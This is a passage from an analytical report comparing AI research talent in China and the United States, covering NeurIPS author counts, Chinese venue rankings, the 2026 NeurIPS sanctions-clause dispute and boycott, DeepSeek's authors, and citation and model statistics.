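American academics also need good papers to get hired and promoted, so the difference is one of degree. It is larger for company researchers, whose employers may prefer that they publish nothing.

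### Do the classes decide where papers go?

The Federation recently moved the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from class A to class B, but Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 conference, over 60% of all submissions. Their interest should have fallen if promotion rules drove submissions, and 雷峰网 concludes that people may overrate the influence of the classes.

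The timing weakens that conclusion. IJCAI usually closes submissions in January, and the new edition of the list is dated March. Researchers may have heard about the downgrade earlier, but many probably submitted before it was final, so the 2027 conference will be a better test.

ICLR offers stronger evidence that researchers don't simply follow the list. The Federation left it out of the previous edition, from 2022, yet mainland China still accounted for about 44% of the papers from the 50 largest contributors in the ICLR analysis that The Star described. Some universities include ICLR in their own lists, so a paper there could still help a researcher's career, but the Federation's approval was evidently not essential.

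IJCAI also reports how many papers each country submitted, which NeurIPS doesn't. It accepted 541 papers from China, or 13.3% of China's submissions. The conference's four largest subject areas had 443 accepted papers, 44.7% of the total, so it accepted about 990 altogether. China had over 60% of submissions but about 55% of acceptances, so the acceptance rate for everyone else was at least 16%.

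Promotion rules could explain this gap if they led Chinese researchers to submit more weak papers, but so could poorer English or less experienced authors. Whatever the cause, peer review removed only a small part of China's advantage in numbers.

### Labs that keep their research to themselves

Several American labs have openly begun to share less of their research. OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on the model. Two months later The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's most senior AI researcher, had told staff to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products.

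In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal approval process and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper that the lab would not now release something like Google's 2017 NeurIPS paper on the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

It is hard to tell how many papers these policies have kept out of NeurIPS. In Carnegie China's ranking of workplaces, Google fell from first in 2022 to seventh in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta dropped out of the top ten. Secrecy could explain these declines, but so could the growth of Chinese universities, since a company can fall in the ranking while publishing as much as before.

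An embargo alone should have a limited effect on a lab's paper count. A paper that misses one conference because of a six-month delay can go to the next, and papers delayed from the year before take its place. The count falls permanently only if the lab blocks papers entirely, or if the results are out of date by the time researchers may submit them.

A fall in papers would also exaggerate the number of missing people, because someone needs only one accepted paper to count as a NeurIPS author. Suppose a group of researchers would normally have two papers each at the conference, and their employer has a 50% chance of blocking each paper. The number of papers would fall by half on average, but 75% of the researchers would still have at least one, so the number of authors would fall by only a quarter.

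Chinese firms have reason to publish, since papers make a company better known to the graduates it wants to hire. Chinese technology companies recruited at booths and on a cruise during ICML in Seoul in July 2026, according to 雷峰网's *ICML 2026现场直击*. But companies that share their research don't always publish it at NeurIPS. DeepSeek first posted the paper on its R1 model online and later published it in *Nature*. The paper's authors would be missing from a NeurIPS count unless they also had a paper at the conference.

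### How many missing researchers would matter

The number of researchers missing from the NeurIPS data who would be needed to change a result depends heavily on the result. Carnegie China counted 25,677 NeurIPS authors in 2025. Based on that total, China's lead over America by workplace is about 1,300 people in The Economist's figures (five percentage points) and about 1,650 in Carnegie China's (6.4 points). Adding that many researchers in America, and none in China, would make the two countries equal.

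Origin needs a slightly longer calculation, because many of the missing researchers in America would themselves have studied in China. Let *N* be the number of authors, *s* the current Chinese share, *u* the Chinese share among the missing people and *t* the share after adding them. If *x* people are missing, then

(*sN* + *ux*) ÷ (*N* + *x*) = *t*, so *x* = *N*(*s* − *t*) ÷ (*t* − *u*).

With *s* at 51% and *u* at 35%, the share that The Economist found among authors in America, the formula gives these numbers.

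| Change in the result | Unseen researchers needed in America |
|---|---|
| China's workplace lead disappears, The Economist's figures | 1,300 |
| China's workplace lead disappears, Carnegie China's figures | 1,650 |
| Chinese-origin share falls from 51% to 50% | 1,700 |
| Chinese-origin share falls from 51% to 48% | 5,900 |
| Chinese-origin share falls from 51% to 45% | 15,400 |

The missing people must also be able to publish at NeurIPS and must not already be on one of the year's papers. Even so, 1,300 to 1,650 is plausible, because it is about one unseen researcher for every five or six American-based authors in the count, and the largest American labs employ thousands of people. Some of DeepMind's staff wouldn't help close the gap, though, because they work in London and a count by location would add them to Britain's total.

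By contrast, 15,400 is 60% of the whole conference. Missing lab staff could plausibly bring the Chinese-origin share down to 45% only if very few of them studied in China. If none did, adding about 3,400 of them would be enough.

These figures also assume that China has no unseen researchers, which is certainly wrong, because Chinese companies have staff who work on products, keep their methods private or publish elsewhere. If China had half as many unseen researchers as America, America would need about 2,600 to 3,300 of them to erase China's workplace lead.

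Counting unseen researchers could raise the 51% share with a Chinese first degree rather than lower it. An estimated 94% of authors working in China took their first degree there, based on The Economist's figures. If unseen researchers in China resemble them, and there are half as many as in America, about 55% of all unseen researchers have a Chinese first degree. Including unseen researchers would raise the share as long as there were more than about 37 in China for every 100 in America.

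Promotion rules have the opposite effect, adding authors in China who might otherwise have published elsewhere or not at all. China's lead in where authors work would disappear if about one in seven authors there had published at NeurIPS only because of those rules. The Chinese-origin share would fall to 45% if the figure were about one in three.

So secrecy and promotion rules together could easily account for China's small lead by workplace, but they would have to be far stronger to overturn its lead by origin. Even if America had 15,400 researchers missing from the data, and all of those without a Chinese first degree had an American one, China would still lead by 45% to about 32%.

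### The sanctions clause of March 2026

On 23 March, two days before The Economist published its analysis, NeurIPS released the handbook for its 2026 main track, starting a dispute that could change who publishes there. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference had explicitly tied submissions to compliance with American sanctions for the first time.

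The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is subject to American law. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that the foundation cannot provide services to "Specially Designated Nationals", the people and organisations whose assets the US Treasury has frozen. The foundation counts peer review, editing and publishing as services, and extends the ban to anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with a listed organisation.

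The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC appear in the tool because they are on a separate list, which stops Americans from investing in companies that the US government links to China's military. So readers reasonably concluded that NeurIPS had banned both companies, and Reuters reported that it had. Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

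News reports added to the confusion by naming different lists. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that about 873 Chinese entities were on the list of Specially Designated Nationals. Yicai (2026) referred instead to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology and does not affect who may publish a paper.

On 25 March, the Federation called the ban a violation of basic academic principles and urged NeurIPS to restore equal rights for all institutions (詹, 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, in the newspaper Guangming Daily). It also asked every computer scientist in China to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it.

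Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, turned down senior roles in the NeurIPS review process, according to Caixin. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused on 26 March to referee any papers. CAST condemned the policy the same day, accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

CAST went further on 27 March. Its *Statement* (2026) said that CAST would no longer accept applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would redirect the funds to conferences in China or to international ones that respect Chinese scholars. NeurIPS 2026 papers would also not count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects, but CAST would still recognise their academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated them fairly.

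NeurIPS apologised the same day, blaming poor communication with its lawyers. It changed the link to point to the narrower list, clarified the text, and said the policy was the same as in earlier years. CAST had probably acted first, because Yicai reported CAST's decision at 11:06 on 27 March, when it was still 26 March in the United States.

Tan welcomed the correction but still objected to American control over academic publishing. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should reveal whether it had asked the Treasury for exemptions. The Treasury has shown flexibility before, in 2004, when it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. That case concerned whole countries, so it doesn't establish what NeurIPS may do for a listed organisation.

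### Did the Federation delist NeurIPS?

AcademicJobs' *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash* says the Federation has removed NeurIPS from its list of recommended venues. If that were true, it would have much greater consequences than CAST's decision, because the list affects careers across Chinese computer science.

The claim is almost certainly wrong. According to 詹, the Federation threatened to remove NeurIPS only if the conference did not correct its mistake promptly. In the South China Morning Post article *The China Computer Federation calls for a boycott of AI conference NeurIPS*, Chow also described a threat to blacklist the conference. NeurIPS changed its policy two days after the Federation's statement.

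The copied rankings also support this, though not conclusively. They still place NeurIPS in class A, and they must date from after IJCAI's downgrade because they place it in class B. But the new edition came out in the same month as the dispute and might predate it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong page lists NeurIPS in class A with its May 2026 deadlines, but NeurIPS could have announced those before the dispute too.

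If NeurIPS kept its class A rating, publishing there still brings most of the career reward it did before. CAST's decision covers only its own projects and travel money, so a university that promotes people for class A papers could still count one from NeurIPS 2026.

### After the apology

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (19 April 2026) reports that the dispute had continued even after the policy that caused it was reversed, and that some Chinese scientists had rejected invitations to help oversee reviewing. CAST is not known to have restored its funding or its credit for NeurIPS 2026 papers since then.

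After NeurIPS's apology, researchers had less than six weeks to reconsider before abstracts were due on 4 May and full papers on 6 May. NeurIPS announced decisions on 24 September. For the first time, the conference has three sites, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, according to NeurIPS (2026).

The Chinese share of the 2026 papers would show how many people joined the boycott, but neither that figure nor the main-track totals for submissions and acceptances appear to be public yet. The position-paper track grew from 496 papers considered in 2025 to about 970 in 2026, an estimate based on the number and share of papers its chairs rejected for AI-written text. This growth is weak evidence about Chinese participation, because the track is small and could have grown even if many Chinese researchers stayed away.

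ICML gives an idea of how many papers NeurIPS might have received without a dispute. Its submission deadline was 28 January, nearly two months before the NeurIPS handbook appeared. *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026) reports that ICML accepted 6,352 papers in 2026. The 536 spotlights were 2.2% of submissions, which implies about 24,000 submissions and an acceptance rate of about 26%.

CAST's decision on travel money may affect who attends more than who publishes. For IJCAI 2026 in Bremen, Germany, 669 people from China registered. Many couldn't come, largely because visa officers had refused them, but their papers still counted. A count of NeurIPS authors would likewise not show a fall in Chinese attendance if Chinese researchers kept publishing there.

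### How rewards can move the next count

Researchers can respond quickly to incentives. In 2026 IJCAI began to charge $100 for each additional paper when an author was on more than one submission, and used the money to pay reviewers. The share of papers whose authors had no other submission rose from 25% to 40%. No corresponding author had more than four accepted papers, whereas some leading researchers used to have eight or more. The fee may not explain all of these changes, but the researchers themselves can hardly have changed so much in a year.

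A boycott could have a similar effect on national shares. The table shows how The Economist's 2025 figures would change if some of the authors who work in China withdrew and the rest of the conference stayed the same.

| Authors in China who stay away | Working in China | Working in the United States | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 32% | 51% |
| 10% | 35% | 33% | 49% |
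| 20% | 32% | 35% | 48% |
| 30% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

If one in five authors working in China boycotted NeurIPS, America would regain the lead by workplace, even though nobody had moved or become a worse researcher. The Chinese-origin share would fall by only about three percentage points, because many Chinese-educated authors work abroad and the boycott would also reduce the total number of authors.

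People who could send the same work elsewhere would also lose little by joining the boycott. ICLR and AAAI are in the same class as NeurIPS, so an academic could avoid NeurIPS and still receive the reward for a class A publication. Those who needed a result sooner, or had already written their paper for the May deadline, had more reason to ignore the Federation's call.

Comparing several conferences would help distinguish a boycott from a change in talent. If China's share of first authors fell at NeurIPS 2026 but not at ICML 2026 or ICLR 2027, researchers probably took their papers elsewhere. The Federation has just added ICLR to class A, though, which could draw more Chinese papers there even without a boycott. A fall at all three would be better evidence that China's share of the field had shrunk.

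## What other counts of AI researchers show

A count of NeurIPS authors leaves out researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all. Some of them appear in a database of published researchers, in staff lists from American labs or on DeepSeek's papers. Other rankings compare countries by their most influential papers and models. China leads America on the broadest of these measures and trails on the most selective. None of these measures independently tests the finding that 51% of NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in China.

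### Active researchers in a publication database

The broadest comparison of AI researchers in China and the West comes from Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, who studied AI research from 2000 to 2024 using the company's Dimensions database of papers, grants and patents. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives his estimate of 30,000 active AI researchers in China. Hook also found that China's AI publications in 2024 matched those of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Times Higher Education overstated this finding in its headline, *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

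Digital Science's newer totals are 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in America, according to 凤凰网. The Economist reports that China has more active researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, but fewer per head than the West. If that comparison uses the same data, Britain and Europe together have fewer than 37,000. Digital Science's totals equal about 36 active researchers per million people in China, which has a population of about 1.4 billion, and about 41 per million in America, which has about 340 million people.

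Neither Ellis nor The Economist explains what makes a researcher "active" or a publication "AI", and the totals depend heavily on both definitions. Hook counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute, counts about 258,000 for the same year, using a different database and a program that labels papers by topic. The gap is even wider for people, with Stanford HAI counting 220,520 AI authors and inventors in America, almost 16 times Digital Science's figure.

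A change of definition may also explain why China's total rose from 30,000 to 51,000. Ellis mentions the 30,000 alongside "a massive student and postdoctoral population", which suggests that the earlier figure left students out. According to The Economist, 47% of China's researchers are students. Without them, the new total would be 27,000, close to the earlier figure.

To calculate the student share, Digital Science probably inferred career stages from publication records, since it could hardly have asked everyone. If so, "student" may mean someone who began publishing recently, and a country where AI research is growing fast will seem to have many students whatever their actual status.

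Leaving students out would reduce China's lead over America from 3.6:1 to about 2.8:1. It could also put China behind the West as a whole, where about 30% of the researchers are students. China would still be ahead only if its total, including students, were at least 32% larger than the West's.

The American total looks too low. Based on The Economist's shares, about 8,200 NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in the United States and 9,500 in China. That would be 59% of all active AI researchers in America but only 19% of those in China. It seems unlikely that well over half of America's active AI researchers had a paper at one conference in one year. Digital Science may require several papers before it counts someone as active, which would exclude many NeurIPS authors, or its definition of AI may leave out much American work. The database would also leave out researchers at secretive labs. It therefore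 probably overstates China's lead, though the lead itself is probably real.

### Chinese graduates at OpenAI and Meta

Staff lists can include people who no longer publish. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China.

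The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably lowers the share with a Chinese degree. If a quarter of the 483 were not researchers or engineers, and none of that quarter had a Chinese degree, the share among the rest would be 20%. On the same assumption about Chinese degrees, the share would reach 35% only if about 207 of the 483 were technical staff. But The Economist counted any Chinese degree, including a master's or doctorate, so the share with a Chinese first degree could be lower than 15%.

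Chinese graduates therefore probably make up a smaller share of OpenAI's technical staff than of NeurIPS authors at American institutions. Doctoral students may account for much of the difference, because American universities have many from China, and their NeurIPS papers count whether or not an American lab later hires them.

If only 20% of the researchers in America who are unseen because of secrecy had studied in China, instead of 35%, it would take about 6,200 of them, not 15,400, to lower the 51% to 45%. The smaller number is still equal to a quarter of all NeurIPS authors, and it assumes that China had no unseen researchers of its own.

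The evidence from Meta suggests the opposite. In June 2025 the company announced the researchers for its new "superintelligence lab", and a leaked list described half of them as being from China. "From China" could refer to birth, citizenship or education, so the figure isn't comparable with a share of first degrees. Meta had also picked these people for one prominent team, so they may be quite unlike its other researchers.

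凤凰网 cites still weaker evidence, a social-media discussion of OpenAI's livestream for an image model in April 2026. Viewers judged that at least half of the young Asian researchers around its chief executive, Sam Altman, were ethnically Chinese. Even if they were right, someone of Chinese descent may have grown up and studied in California.

### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the 223 people named in the first five papers from DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. They used OpenAlex, a free research catalogue that links authors to the institutions listed on their publications. Of the 201 people with a known affiliation, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one.

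An update from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, added two papers and raised the number of people to 356. The result barely changed. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

That share would be 41% of all 356 people if none of the missing 85 had stayed in China throughout, and 65% if all had. The higher end is more plausible. In the 2025 study, the ten people with profiles but no known affiliation had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. Junior staff have had less time to work abroad.

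Affiliations on papers are a poor substitute for a CV. A Chinese researcher who took a master's degree in London but published nothing there will seem never to have left China. Such gaps would make DeepSeek's staff look more home-grown than they are.

Merging different people who share a name has the opposite effect, and OpenAlex has probably done this to some authors in the 2025 data. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center and Pfizer, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. The data also show Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

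Another sign of merged profiles is that the average DeepSeek author had 61 publications. Liang described the team as mostly recent graduates, with a few people still working on doctorates, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*. Zegart and Johnston take the publication records as evidence that the team was more experienced than its reputation suggested. But a merged profile combines several people's papers, citations and employers, which could also help explain why the researchers with American affiliations seem to be the most accomplished.

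In 2025, 31 people had contributed to all five DeepSeek papers, and 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had been only at Chinese institutions. In the 2026 update, 31 people had contributed to all seven papers, but only ten had purely Chinese careers. These are the same 31 people, unless the update's stricter rules for inclusion changed the list. Four of them are unlikely to have moved abroad and kept working on every DeepSeek paper, so the records probably changed.

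The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston count 18 core contributors and link at least four to foreign institutions: Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. Both findings can be true, because a research visit can produce a foreign affiliation without a degree. Some of the links may also be wrong, since Yang's include the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug-research company.

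The core group is also a small part of the staff. The paper on V3, the model underlying R1, lists 197 authors, 49 of whom worked on data annotation, business or compliance, or combined one of these with research. The Economist's finding about 18 leading researchers therefore may not apply to the whole company.

DeepSeek's papers can't show how often Chinese researchers return from abroad, because people who studied in America and stayed there would rarely appear on them. The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile contributors had ended up in China, and described American institutions as training researchers who then leave. For a Chinese company, that figure is surprisingly far below 100%, which may be another result of misidentifying contributors. Among NeurIPS authors, who may work anywhere, 28% of those with a Chinese first degree and a foreign graduate degree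 were in China.

### Highly cited papers and notable models

Stanford HAI also compares countries by each year's 100 most-cited AI publications. A country gets one point for each paper with at least one author there, so a joint Chinese-American paper counts for both.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

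America still led China in 2024, but its lead had shrunk from 31 papers to five. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China ahead. The Economist's ranking of NeurIPS first authors appears to count Hong Kong that way.

Citations take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list will change. Citation counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Papers from industry fell from 19 of the top 100 in 2022 to six in 2024, while companies still built almost all the leading models. If American labs withhold more research than Chinese ones, the list understates American research.

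Stanford HAI counts models using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects "notable" ones for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. In 2025 the list had 50 models from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Each model is counted under the country of its developers' institutions, so GPT-5 counts as American wherever its contributors studied.

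A few companies strongly influence these totals. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. A company that issues many versions of a model can raise its country's total without having more advanced models. Choosing models by hand may also favour those that get attention in English, which would lower China's total.

### How these measures compare with NeurIPS

The table divides China's figure by America's for each measure. All but the first two rows come from Stanford HAI.

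| Measure | China | United States | China relative to America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers (Digital Science) | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2025 (The Economist) | 37% | 32% | 1.2 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.2 |
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Top 100 cited papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 |

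China's advantage tends to shrink as the measure becomes more selective. It is largest for patents, which differ greatly in value, smaller at NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submissions, and absent among the most cited papers. America also leads in patents when citations are counted instead. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 30%, although inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

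Digital Science's count of where researchers work also puts China ahead, but by a much larger margin than the NeurIPS counts do. Stanford HAI calls the United States "home to more AI talent than any other country", but its data cannot support a comparison with China because they come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI authors and inventors outside China.

Several sources show a similar change over time. America's share of both NeurIPS authors and the most cited papers fell. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. Zeki doesn't identify talent in China, so this figure provides little evidence about departures to Chinese employers.

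Data on DeepSeek's researchers support the NeurIPS finding that many Chinese researchers now build careers without leaving the country, but DeepSeek is only one company. The Economist's figures imply that about 84% of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors working in China had never left for a degree. The figure for DeepSeek's researchers is lower, at 53.5%, probably because it excludes anyone with a foreign affiliation of any kind, including a research visit or an affiliation matched to them by mistake.

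The Economist's findings on where researchers began their careers have the least independent support. Digital Science counts researchers by where they work, the Meta list has no clear definition, and DeepSeek hires mainly in China. The count of GPT-5's contributors is the closest match, but it covers only one American company. Carnegie China has the only other broad count of first degrees, and it also uses NeurIPS.

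### From headcount to leadership

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in late 2025 that America could "absolutely" fall behind China. According to The Economist, he also believes that for a country to lead in AI, "winning developers is everything". Nvidia earns its money from developers who use its chips, so Huang has a commercial reason to stress their importance, though that doesn't determine whether he is right.

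Hook argues that a large, well-trained workforce will start many companies, so China benefits from having so many graduates even if most never make an important discovery. The Economist adds that having more people who understand AI raises the chances of a breakthrough and helps new technology spread faster. Spreading technology doesn't require elite researchers, so Digital Science's broad count is more relevant to it than a count of NeurIPS authors.

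But researchers also need computing power, which is a large part of the case against equating headcount with leadership. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country's progress were proportional to √(*R* × *C*), where *R* is its number of researchers and *C* its computing power. With 16% more researchers than America, as at NeurIPS, China would need 86% of America's computing power to keep pace. With 3.6 times as many, as in Digital Science's data, it would need only 27%. The choice of count therefore greatly affects the conclusion.

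America's advantage in computing is probably large. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, although the count doesn't reflect their size. American engineers also have better access to Nvidia's most advanced chips and to capital. China has responded to American export controls by giving its heaviest state support to semiconductors, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank on China.

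Hook sees DeepSeek as proof that Chinese researchers can work around the chip restrictions. The reported $6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 would support that view, but it covers only the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates of closer to half a billion dollars for all the computing, so DeepSeek still needed many chips, even though its researchers used them efficiently.

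Damien Ma and Binyi Yang note in the Carnegie Endowment study that American labs still release the most capable models first, with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, close behind. Many of the people who build the American models studied in China, so one country can train the most researchers while another gets much of the benefit. Huxiu distinguishes China's strength in training people from America's in attracting them, and argues that the outcome will depend on how well each country combines talent with capital, computing and industry.

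America's present lead in models doesn't refute Huang. If headcount matters as much as Huang believes, its effect on models may not have appeared yet. In 2022 American institutions still had many more NeurIPS authors than Chinese ones, and a doctoral student who published in 2025 may not lead a major project until the 2030s. The most cited papers offer some support for a delayed effect, since China's total rose from about half of America's in 2021 to nearly 90% of it in 2024. Liang said in an interview about DeepSeek's V2 model that the top 50 people might well be outside China, but "maybe we can create such people ourselves".
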